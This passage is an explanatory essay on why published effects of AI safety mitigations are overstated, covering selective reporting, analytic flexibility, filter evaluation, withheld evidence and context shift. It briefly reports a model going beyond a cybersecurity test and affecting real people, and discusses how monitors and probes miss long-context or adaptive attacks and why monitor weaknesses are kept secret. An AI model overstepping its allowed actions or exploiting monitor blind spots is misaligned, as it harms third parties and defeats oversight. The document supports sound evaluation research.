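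The model needs some non-significant results, because if almost none have appeared, the data can't show how many are missing. In the simulations in *External anchors*, a standard model with a step at the significance threshold often gave an extreme solution, and its 90% intervals contained the true value only 20% of the time, even though its assumptions were correct.

Estimates of this inflation can also fail if researchers adjust their analyses until a result becomes significant (p-hacking). Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, show that adjustments that change a result a lot always make the inflation worse. Small adjustments can reduce the average inflation when selection is strong, because they add results that would otherwise have just missed significance, and these are less extreme than the lucky results already published.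 When selection is weak, many of those results would have been published anyway, so the adjustments only inflate them. Cai and colleagues applied their model to research on nudges and development aid and found suggestive evidence that both patterns occur.

No correction works well everywhere. Inventors of a method tend to test it on data that suit it, so Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, ran many corrections on the same collection of simulated literatures. Most very often found an effect where none existed. A corrected average that remained significant was therefore weak evidence of a real effect, while a non-significant one was fairly good evidence against it. The one exception was a method that averages several corrections. Bartoš helped to develop it, and Maier and colleagues used it on nudges.

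Finding no sign of selection is also weak evidence that there was none. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) compared several tests on simulated literatures of at least 100 studies, and none had acceptable power, including one that looks for a jump at the significance line. A reader with 15 papers on a safety method has little chance of detecting selection with such tests.

### Shrinking a single result

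Someone who has only one result can pull it toward what similar interventions usually achieve. Suppose the true effects of similar mitigations are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ. This distribution is called the prior. The corrected estimate is then:

shrunken estimate = reported estimate × τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

The correction shrinks a noisy result much more than a precise one. If τ is 3 pp, the multiplier for the 9.5 pp result from 200 prompts per arm is 9/(9 + 15), or 0.37, which gives 3.6 pp. With 5,000 prompts per arm, the multiplier would be 0.94.

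If the prior is right, the correction removes the winner's curse on average over many mitigations, however the results were selected. A significance filter changes which estimates readers see, but it doesn't change the spread of true effects among mitigations with the same estimate. The correction can still be wrong for any one mitigation.

The right prior is hard to find. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, built one from 23,747 medical trials in the Cochrane database of systematic reviews. The median trial had a power of only 13%, and a significant result from a trial with that power would exaggerate the effect by a factor of 2.9. Across all the trials, they estimated that a result just over the significance threshold is typically about 1.7 times too large. They expected some statisticians to object to treating a new trial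 as another member of such a mixed collection.

That objection is much stronger for AI mitigations, since medical trials provide little evidence about how well input filters work. A prior based on published AI results would itself be inflated. If those results suggested a τ of 10 pp, the 9.5 pp estimate would shrink only to 8.3 pp. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) similarly warns that in product experiments, a badly fitted prior can leave most of the exaggeration in place, and one that is too optimistic can increase it. A company with a complete log of its own tests could build a better prior than any outsider.

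### Evidence from machine learning and AI safety

No known study has measured how much selective publication inflates the reported effects of AI safety mitigations. The best evidence from machine learning comes from a narrow field that uses neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared the two methods on speed or the amount of computation required. Neural networks did better in 76 of them and worse in four. In a separate random sample, 220 of the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results mentioned only positive ones, and none mentioned only negative ones.

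High success rates don't prove selection, because researchers may try mainly things that work. McGreivy and Hakim therefore compared the 76 winning articles with 60 articles on a type of neural network that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Both groups reported accuracy, so both had reason to report speed. In the first group, 80% of abstracts reported speed, compared with 8% in the second. Only 12% of the second group mentioned relative speed anywhere. This is strong evidence that researchers in the field leave out unfavourable comparisons. It is less clear how many whole studies went unpublished, and McGreivy and Hakim say their evidence falls short of proof.

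Measuring selection across machine learning is hard because many papers report neither a standard error nor an effect on a common scale. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to save computation by using only part of a system for each input, counted how many papers reported improvements. Funnel plots don't work on such counts, so the review compared preprints with papers that had a named journal or conference. That comparison can detect selection by reviewers, but it misses every study that nobody wrote up.

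The only audits of alignment research are small. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, judged that one met the paper's standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. In a separate audit, eight influential papers all scored zero on a principle that covers reporting of failures, conflicts of interest and record-keeping. One person did most of the coding, and the eight papers weren't a random sample. More importantly, a score for incomplete reporting doesn't show how many results are missing or how good the missing ones were.

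A larger study is feasible. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the articles that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. The same method could cover every paper on AI safety, but whoever ran the study would need to decide what counts as a null finding, since many AI safety papers don't test for significance.

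They would also need to allow for the number of results in each paper. In ecology, Žanko and Culina's *The significance gap* found that half of individual results were significant and that the typical study had 30 results. With that many results, about 99% of studies would contain a significant one by chance alone if the results were independent. The paper's finding that 98.9% of studies had at least one therefore need not reflect a strict filter. AI papers often report dozens of combinations of models and benchmarks, so nearly all of them will contain a success of some kind.

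### Attempts to publish negative results

Some researchers do publish disappointing safety results. *Phantom Gains*, for example, reports an apparent drop in refusals that vanished with more prompts. Proposals to make publishing such results routine have met practical objections. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a venue that would accept studies before anyone knew the results. It notes that a failed attempt is little evidence against a technique unless the team was competent, so someone would have to review the work, which may be a poor use of good reviewers' time. Some research would also stay private, and some results would be dangerous to publish. The author concludes that the full scheme isn't a very good idea and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead. *Reproducibility* (2025) similarly recommends funding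 conference workshops on negative results.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) argues, without new data, that failed experiments are now worth publishing because language models can search thousands of them, more than any person would have time to read. Lee agrees that a flood of careless reports would be useless, and proposes separating sound studies that found no effect from studies that failed because of their methods. For estimating inflation, though, even a bare table of results would help, as long as it included every test.

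### Where AI tests differ

In AI research, the filter is often whether a method beats the baseline, which is either the best existing method or the system without the mitigation. This sets *c* in the formula to zero. With 200 prompts per arm, the mitigation with a true effect of 3 pp would pass 78% of the time, and the average passing result would be 4.5 pp. This filter exaggerates the effect much less than the significance filter does, but half of all useless mitigations would also pass, with an average apparent effect of 3.2 pp. A shortage of results just below the baseline would be a sign of this filter.

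Researchers can also pass this filter by comparing their method with a weak baseline, and a larger sample won't correct that problem. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten comparisons from the fluid-flow articles with stronger baselines, the standard method performed better in seven.

Testing on more prompts reduces the exaggeration caused by luck in the choice of prompts, as long as the prompts are reasonably independent, and it takes little compute. Going from 200 to 5,000 prompts per arm cuts the exaggeration under the significance filter from 6.5 pp to about 0.05 pp. But the results of safety training also vary from one training run to the next, and more prompts don't average out that variation. If it has a standard deviation of 3 pp, a test of a single trained model can't have a standard error below 3 pp, even with a million prompts. Averaging it out requires training the model several times,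 which takes far more compute.

Because mitigation tests are easy to repeat, the replication method of Andrews and Kasy is also unusually practical here. A team could draw a random sample of published tests, rerun each on fresh prompts of the same kind with the same model and grader, and publish all the results. The gap between the original and repeated effects would measure inflation separately from context shift, and the pattern of the pairs would show how much more likely good results are to be published.

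## Checking choices inside a study and results left out

Rerunning a published test on fresh prompts shows how much of the reported effect was luck, but it keeps the original team's model, grader and counting rules. If the team chose those because they made the mitigation look good, the rerun will have the same bias. So readers also need to know what other choices the team could have made and which tests it ran but didn't report.

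### Choices open to the researcher

Someone who runs an experiment on a language model makes dozens of small decisions. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists about thirty that a researcher can adjust until the expected result appears. Most of them apply to tests of safety mitigations too:

| Choice | How it can make a mitigation look better |
|---|---|
| Model version | Try several versions and report the one that responds best |
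| Prompt wording | Reword the safety instruction or the test requests until the gap between the arms widens |
| Sampling settings | Pick the level of randomness in the replies at which the treated arm does best |
| Computing budget | Give the treated arm more room to reason before it answers |
| Retries | Ask again when the treated arm fails, but not when the control arm does |
| Refusals | Count empty or garbled replies as refusals |
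| Grader | Use whichever human or automatic grader finds the bigger difference |
| Outcome | Measure several kinds of harm and report the one that fell most |
| Exclusions | Drop prompts or whole runs after seeing the results |

A few of these would be plainly dishonest if someone did them on purpose. Most are ordinary decisions that somebody has to make, and the answer can depend heavily on them. Suppose a team sends 200 harmful requests to each arm and sorts the replies into three groups:

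| | Without mitigation | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 60 | 40 |
| Clear refusal | 100 | 100 |
| Empty or garbled reply | 40 | 60 |

Harmful replies fall from 30% to 20% of all replies, an effect of 10 percentage points. If the team excludes empty and garbled replies as technical errors, the harmful share falls from 37.5% to 28.6%, or 8.9 points. If it counts clear refusals instead of harmful replies, both arms score 50% and the mitigation seems to do nothing. If it also counts empty and garbled replies as refusals, the refusal rate rises from 70% to 80%.

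Each of these rules can be defended. Dropping the garbled replies is right if a server fault caused them but wrong if the mitigation did, because the mitigation would then be preventing some harm by breaking the model, probably for harmless requests too. The researcher Gringras found that the scoring rule can even reverse a result.

Excluding results can make a useless mitigation look effective. Suppose a team has 400 jailbreak prompts, each of which gets a harmful reply from the unprotected model half the time. The team tries each prompt once, keeps the 200 that work, and records a 100% failure rate for the control arm. It then tries those 200 prompts on a model with a useless mitigation and gets about 100 harmful replies, so the mitigation appears to cut failures by 50 percentage points. But about 100 would also have worked on a second attempt against the unprotected model. Attack collections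 often consist of prompts that have already succeeded, so it is worth checking that both arms got a fresh attempt.

### Why searching is easy and leaves no trace

Researchers in psychology have long known that this kind of flexibility produces false findings. But trying another version of an experiment on people means recruiting and paying more participants, and often another ethics review. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Experiments on AI agents are flexible like psychology experiments and cheap to rerun like benchmarks; according to Vaccaro, one more trial takes seconds and costs cents.

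A team that runs an established set of harmful requests through an established grader has fewer decisions to make than a team that writes its own scenarios. Researchers studying a new kind of misbehaviour usually have to write their own.

Papers rarely report the abandoned versions of an experiment. A researcher can report results from one company's model without mentioning that two others were tested, or print the final prompt without the earlier drafts. This doesn't require bad faith. Improving a prompt is a normal part of designing an experiment, and a researcher who stops at the fifteenth draft because it "finally works" may not think of the first fourteen as results. But if "works" meant that the mitigation showed an effect, the researcher chose the prompt based on its result.

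Publishing the code is a partial remedy, because it lets other people confirm that the final version gives the reported numbers and test different settings. Vaccaro objects that the code doesn't record the versions the researchers tried and dropped, and that reviewers with deadlines and other researchers with computing bills seldom look for them. The people who ran the study already know what they tried, and could report it with much less effort than an outsider would need to reconstruct it.

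### One question tested in 2,430 ways

To see how far such choices can move a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, which is people's tendency to shift their numerical estimates towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro measured it with an index on which zero means no anchoring and a positive value means the estimate moved towards the number. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

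The simulation covered every combination of nine models from three families, three system prompts (instructions that set up the conversation), three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 specifications, or complete sets of choices. Some produced a negative index, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor. Others produced an index above 1.0, well beyond the human range.

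A researcher could therefore have reported that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that they do the reverse. Including more models wouldn't necessarily have kept readers from being misled, because a researcher with nine to choose from could present three that agreed, from three different companies, and describe the finding as consistent across models.

Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and doesn't conclude whether language models really anchor. It is also only a loose measure of how much flexible analysis distorts results. Of the six choices, only the outlier rule concerns how to analyse the data. The other five change what the experiment tests, and models may well differ in how strongly they anchor. The lowest and highest of 2,430 estimates would also be some way apart by chance. The range therefore shows how much selection could change a reported result,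 but is little evidence of how much it typically does.

When a safety mitigation's effect varies across models, whether the reported effect is inflated depends on what the team claims. If a safety prompt works on one model and fails on another, a report that it works on the first is accurate, and its failure on the second is context shift. But if the team tested nine models, reported only the three on which the prompt worked, and claimed that it works on language models in general, the reported effect is inflated.

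### Making and reading a specification curve

Vaccaro displayed the 2,430 results as a specification curve, which shows how a finding depends on the choices behind it. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also criticised the nudge meta-analysis, developed this method.

The researcher first lists the choices and the defensible options for each, then runs every combination, or a random sample if there are too many. The next step is to sort the estimated effects from smallest to largest and plot them in a line. A grid below the line marks which options produced each estimate. An invented test of a safety prompt, with two wordings, two graders and two ways of handling empty replies, would give a curve of eight points:

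| Reduction in harmful replies | Wording | Grader | Empty replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 pp | A | Strict | Dropped |
| 1 pp | A | Strict | Counted as safe |
| 2 pp | A | Lenient | Dropped |
| 4 pp | A | Lenient | Counted as safe |
| 9 pp | B | Strict | Dropped |
| 11 pp | B | Strict | Counted as safe |
| 12 pp | B | Lenient | Dropped |
| 14 pp | B | Lenient | Counted as safe |

The height of the curve shows whether the effect usually appears, and the grid shows which choices it depends on. Here, all four results for wording B are higher than all four for wording A. Switching from A to B adds 10 pp, the lenient grader adds 3 pp, and counting empty replies as safe adds 2 pp. Someone who saw only the bottom row would correctly conclude that wording B helps, but would overestimate its effect by up to 5 pp and might wrongly expect wording A to work too.

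The median of the eight results is 6.5 percentage points, which does not describe the effect of either wording. A median is useful when the options are interchangeable ways of measuring the same thing. Here one option is a different mitigation, so the results need separate curves.

Four similar results for wording B do not amount to four confirmations, because they come from one set of replies that the team graded and counted in different ways. An unlucky batch of prompts would affect all four. To test whether chance could explain the whole curve, a researcher can randomly swap the treated and control labels within each pair of replies, redraw the curve, and repeat this hundreds of times. If the real curve is higher than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

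The curve can still mislead because researchers choose which options to include. Ten near-identical versions of wording B would pull the median up, and a badly designed grader would add unreliable results. The safest course is to settle the list of options before running anything and to report every result, as Vaccaro's template for registering experiments requires.

### Separating the filter's work from the model's

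When a filtered system refuses a harmful request, either the filter blocked it or the filter let it through and the model declined to answer. When a company reports that its filtered system refuses 90% of harmful requests, the figure includes both kinds of refusal, so part of it is due to the model's safety training.

Say a model refuses 800 of 1,000 harmful requests on its own and answers the other 200. A team tries two filters in front of it:

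| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the filter blocks | 700 | 150 |
| Blocked requests the model would have answered | 100 | 120 |
| Total refusals, by filter or model | 900 | 920 |
| Filter's share of those refusals | 78% | 16% |
| Harmful replies that remain | 100 | 80 |
| Effect compared with the model alone | 10 pp | 12 pp |

Filter B prevents more harm than Filter A, even though it blocks far fewer requests. Filter A blocks 70% of all requests and produces most of the refusals, but the model would have refused six out of seven of the requests it blocks anyway.

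The only way to find the effect in the last row is to run the same model on the same requests without the filter, as Anthropic did when it tested its classifiers in 2025.

The filter's share of refusals is easy to calculate, because a blocked request gets a standard message and never reaches the model. But the share is unstable and a poor measure of harm prevented. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that the share of refusals credited to a filter ranged from 0% to 99% across test settings that would look the same in a typical results table.

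Overlap between a filter and the model's own refusals can be useful as a backup. If an update weakened those refusals, filter A would still block 600 of the requests that the model used to decline, while filter B would block only 30. A team that wants a backup might prefer filter A, but it should then test the filter with a model that refuses less and state that the reported figure comes from that test. A filter's effect also depends on the model it is used with, so a 10 percentage point effect measured this year could shrink if the next model refuses the requests that the filter blocks.

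A filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. Both arms therefore need harmless requests too, to show how many useful answers the filter blocks.

### Testing only before or only after mitigation

Most developers' safety reports haven't allowed this kind of comparison. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain that tests before mitigation estimate how much harm someone could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model, while tests after mitigation show how the public version responds.

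The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, credited OpenAI with reporting both for its o1 model. Meta published a single sentence on whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and didn't say which version it had tested. In a separate cybersecurity study, models that Meta described as having no guardrails still refused some requests. Using such models as the control arm makes a mitigation look weaker than it is, because both arms include some of the safety training. Anthropic used what it called "low-refusal" versions of its models but didn't state how often they refused.

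Finding a proper control can be hard even for a willing company. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so there may never have been a version without safety training. Bowen and colleagues say that the company must then build a "helpful-only" model. This model may differ from the released one in other ways, so it is a better guide to what the system could do if misused than to the exact effect of the safety training. Controls are easier to find for filters and monitors, because the company can switch them off.

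Even a report with results from before and after mitigation may not show the mitigation's effect. Companies often test knowledge before mitigation and refusals after it, and these results can't be subtracted from each other. Bowen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on four released models, using a chemistry quiz as a stand-in for testing the pre-mitigation versions, which they couldn't obtain. GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the quiz, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous chemistry requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but scored only 45% on the quiz, so a failure of its safeguards would matter less. The two tests together give more information about risk than either alone. But to measure a mitigation's effect, the researchers would have needed to use the same requests and measure the same outcome with and without it.

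In early 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other access. That has changed, at least for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it is now standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the cyber safeguards that ship with released models. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 this way. Measuring the safeguards' effect still requires a matching run with them on. Tests without the safeguards also leave in place the mitigations that come from the model's own training.

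The British tests also show why companies hesitate to hand over unprotected models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does in such tests. Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify keeping some results from the public, and suggest companies give the full methods and results to government institutes instead. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers went further and called for comparing each model's risk with and without mitigations.

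### Undisclosed test variants

Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish the score of only one. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that measures general quality, not safety. Visitors type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each model's score depends on its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

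Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test several variants in private, withdraw scores they didn't like and publish the best. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in a single month before the release of Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, with independent errors in their scores, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average.

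Repeated access to a test can also raise scores for reasons other than luck. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set drawn from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Collecting more votes wouldn't remove that gain, because the model had become better at those prompts. Users elsewhere may ask for different things, so any shortfall there would be context shift.

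Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They also acknowledge good reasons for private testing, since it lets developers get feedback on unfinished models, and voters might judge the replies differently if they knew whose model it was. They propose allowing at most three private variants at a time and publishing every score permanently. They had first questioned the organisers in November 2024 about how often different companies' models appeared. The next month, the organisers published a policy that promised consistent treatment, but the researchers continued to see disparities.

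Choosing the best of 27 variants is sensible product development. A company that tried 27 versions of a safety filter should likewise release the best one, but it should retest that version before reporting a score. Readers also need to know whether the company released the version it tested. On Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model on the public leaderboard was the one available to customers.

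### Evidence withheld from a public report

Outsiders rarely see both a company's public safety evidence and what the company left out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. Part of that argument relies on monitors that look for dangerous behaviour when the company's own staff use the models. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, read an internal version of the report. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

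In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) still agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or safety training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A reader of the public version could therefore have reached much the same conclusion about the risk but overestimated how much the monitors reduced it.

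Leaving such examples out can be reasonable. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic kept weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public version so that they wouldn't end up in search engines and training data, where a future model could learn from them how to avoid the monitors.

But the cases most worth hiding for this reason are those where the monitor failed, so withholding them will make the monitor look better even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a monitor catches 45 of 50 test cases that a company publishes and 5 of 15 that it withholds. The published catch rate is 90%, but the rate across all 65 cases is 77%. The company could avoid misleading anyone by publishing the total, 50 out of 65, and keeping only the details of the 15 cases secret.

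METR's access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they couldn't have noticed anything the report omitted. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and none affected its conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic shared extensive private data for the study but, according to the report, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, especially for a company worried about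 how fast the field is moving, but it means outsiders have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

METR was able to state its main conclusions and list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

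A short statement can tell readers whether redactions affect a report's conclusions without revealing any secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Companies could ask an outside reviewer for such a statement about each major safety figure, including whether the withheld results would make the effect look larger or smaller.

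Criticism can also lead a company to revise its claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the argument didn't adequately support the conclusion. METR later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the same lines.

Companies do report some unfavourable facts. The August report disclosed a fault in a safety classifier that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It also described an incident in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Another company might have published neither and would have looked safer. Comparing companies by the number of problems in their reports would therefore penalise the more candid ones.

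If companies had to report the same kinds of results for each mitigation, readers could at least see when a result was missing. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or refute.

### Questions to ask about a reported effect

- Did the team fix the model version, prompts, settings, grader and exclusions before it saw any results?
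- How many other combinations or versions did it try, and what did they show?
- How did it count refusals, empty replies and retries, and did it treat both arms alike?
- How did the same model do on the same requests without the mitigation?
- How many harmless requests did the mitigation block or spoil?
- Is the system that the company tested the one that it released?
- What did the company withhold, and has anyone independent said whether it would change the result?

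## Checking whether the effect carries over to the conditions of use

Even if a company settles its choices in advance and reports every result, context shift can make its published figure overstate what a mitigation does for its users. The company can calculate some of this shift but has to measure most of it.

### Averaging over kinds of input

Most mitigations work better on some inputs than on others. The effect in use is the effect on each kind of input, averaged by how common that kind is in use:

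effect in use = sum over all kinds of (share of that kind in use × effect on that kind)

Suppose a company tests an input filter on three kinds of attempt to get harmful instructions:

| Kind of attempt | Failures without filter | Failures with filter | Effect | Share in test | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 30% | 6% | 24 pp | 70% | 30% |
| Long conversation | 40% | 24% | 16 pp | 20% | 30% |
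| Long document | 50% | 48% | 2 pp | 10% | 40% |

The average effect in the test is 0.7 × 24 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.1 × 2, or 20.2 percentage points. With the shares found in actual use, it is 0.3 × 24 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.4 × 2, or 12.8 points. The average drops because people send more of the kinds the filter handles badly, even though it works as well on each kind as it did in the test. A company can estimate these shares from its own traffic.

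Relative effects should be weighted by each kind's share of the failures that would occur without the mitigation. The filter removes 80%, 40% and 4% of failures on the three kinds, and averaging those figures by the shares in use gives 38%. The true figure is 31%. Without the filter, 41% of attempts in use would fail, almost half of them on long documents, and the filter lowers that rate by 12.8 percentage points, which is 31% of 41%.

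Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the company made 1,000 attempts in each arm, only 100 involved long documents, and those now carry 40% of the weight, so the standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.2 points. A company that knows the mix in advance can avoid this by testing more of the kinds of attempt that matter most in use.

The formula can't give the overall effect if the company never tested one of the kinds. If long documents were left out, the known terms add up to 7.2 + 4.8 = 12 points, and the last term is 40% of an unknown number. Dividing 12 by the 60% of attempts that the test covered gives 20 points, but that is right only if the filter works equally well on long documents. Running the unguarded model on long documents would at least show that half of those attempts fail. The overall effect would then be between 12 points, if the filter does nothing for long documents,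 and 32 points, if it stops every failure. If the filter could make matters worse, the lower limit would be below 12. More testing on the other two kinds would not narrow this range.

The calculation also assumes that the effect on each kind is the same in use as in the test. This may not hold if the company changes the software or the model, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

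### Question format and scaffold

Most safety benchmarks put a question straight to the model and grade the answer. In many products, the model sits inside a scaffold, which is software that splits tasks, calls tools or combines answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change models' safety scores. The study gave six leading models largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusing the right requests. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

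| Scaffold | How it works | Change in safe answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model reasons and calls simple tools in a loop | −0.8 pp (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the draft answer | −0.8 pp (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results | −7.3 pp (−8.1 to −6.4) |

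When the models answered directly, 75.9% of answers were safe. Gringras had decided in advance to treat any rate less than 2 percentage points above or below this as practically equivalent, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both met that standard. This is stronger evidence of equivalence than a non-significant difference would be.

But these are averages over all the models and benchmarks. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Yet it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company relying on the average would therefore have misjudged the effect on either model.

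Part of the loss under map-reduce comes from how the scaffold handles multiple-choice questions. When it splits a question into parts, the calls that work on those parts usually don't see the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four of the five models tested, but none in Llama 4. The change also altered the prompts in other ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the missing options.

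A separate experiment with 4,400 evaluations compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. The format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on misconceptions and 19.6 higher on sycophancy. The format also changed which model did best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% on multiple-choice questions, but Opus led by 75% to 60% on open-ended ones.

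The two formats were also graded differently, with a program reading off the multiple-choice answers and a language model judging the open-ended ones. The experiment therefore can't establish how much of the gap is context shift, where models really do answer open questions differently, and how much is inflation from a judge that was too lenient.

More importantly, Gringras measured safety scores, not the effect of a mitigation. Suppose a safety-trained model scores 76% when asked directly and 69% inside a scaffold. If the same model without safety training would score 50% and 43%, the training adds 26 points in both settings, so its effect carries over fully. If the model without safety training would instead score 50% in both settings, the effect shrinks from 26 points to 19. Distinguishing these cases requires running the model without safety training inside the scaffold as a control.

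One part of the study comes close to testing a mitigation. Gringras had the models review their answers to the bias questions, with instructions that ranged from neutral to aggressive. The aggressive bias review lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points in Opus 4.6 and 22 points in Mistral Large 2. The models tended to answer that a question "cannot be determined" even when the passage contained the answer. A developer who had tried this review only on Opus would have had little reason to expect the much larger drop in Mistral.

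### Short and long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives a clear example of a safety tool failing on an untested kind of input. The researchers built monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitors used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe adds very little to the cost of running the model because the model computes those numbers anyway, while having a second language model read every request can double the cost.

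The researchers trained most of their probes only on short texts and tested them on long ones, such as a harmful request placed before, after or between large amounts of computer code. The ordinary long texts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| How the probe combines its scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
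| Plain average over the whole text | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the whole text | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single-token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average within any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long texts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging fails on long texts because it dilutes the signal. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes about one part in 9,000 to a plain average. The weighted average gives more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, but this wasn't enough. Taking the highest score avoids dilution but can cause false alarms, probably because a long text has many more chances to produce a stray high score. Averaging within a short window smooths out isolated spikes while keeping a harmful passage detectable.

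Training on long texts also solved the problem, but raised the cost of training 22-fold. The window method achieved similar results with only short training texts. Kramár and colleagues also tried passing uncertain cases to a language model. Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

The weighted-average probe caught 90% of short attacks and the window probe caught 91%, so a test on only short attacks would have shown almost no difference between them. They caught 64% and 74% of the conversations that turned harmful over several messages. If 60% of the attacks in use are short, 20% are conversations of this kind, and 20% are long, the reweighting formula gives overall catch rates of 69% and 89%. To turn these into effects, the company would also need to know how many of the caught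 requests the model would have refused anyway.

The mix of harmful and harmless inputs also affects how many alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of long attacks and ordinary long texts, nearly 99% of the window probe's alarms would be correct. If only 100 in a million long texts were attacks, the probe would catch 97 of them and also flag about 12,300 ordinary texts, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The probe's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, a company that blocked every flagged text would mostly block harmless ones.

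The findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini. However, the error rates above come from test sets, and problems remained after the problem of length was solved. The window probe still missed 26% of the harmful conversations. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to a defence. Such attackers can shift the mix of inputs towards those the defence handles worst.

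Their test design is worth copying. They kept long texts out of both the training data and the data used to set each probe's alarm threshold, so the results show how the probes handle a kind of input they weren't trained or tuned on. For ordinary short prompts, they trained the probes on traffic from one Google product and tested them on traffic from another.

### Changes to the model

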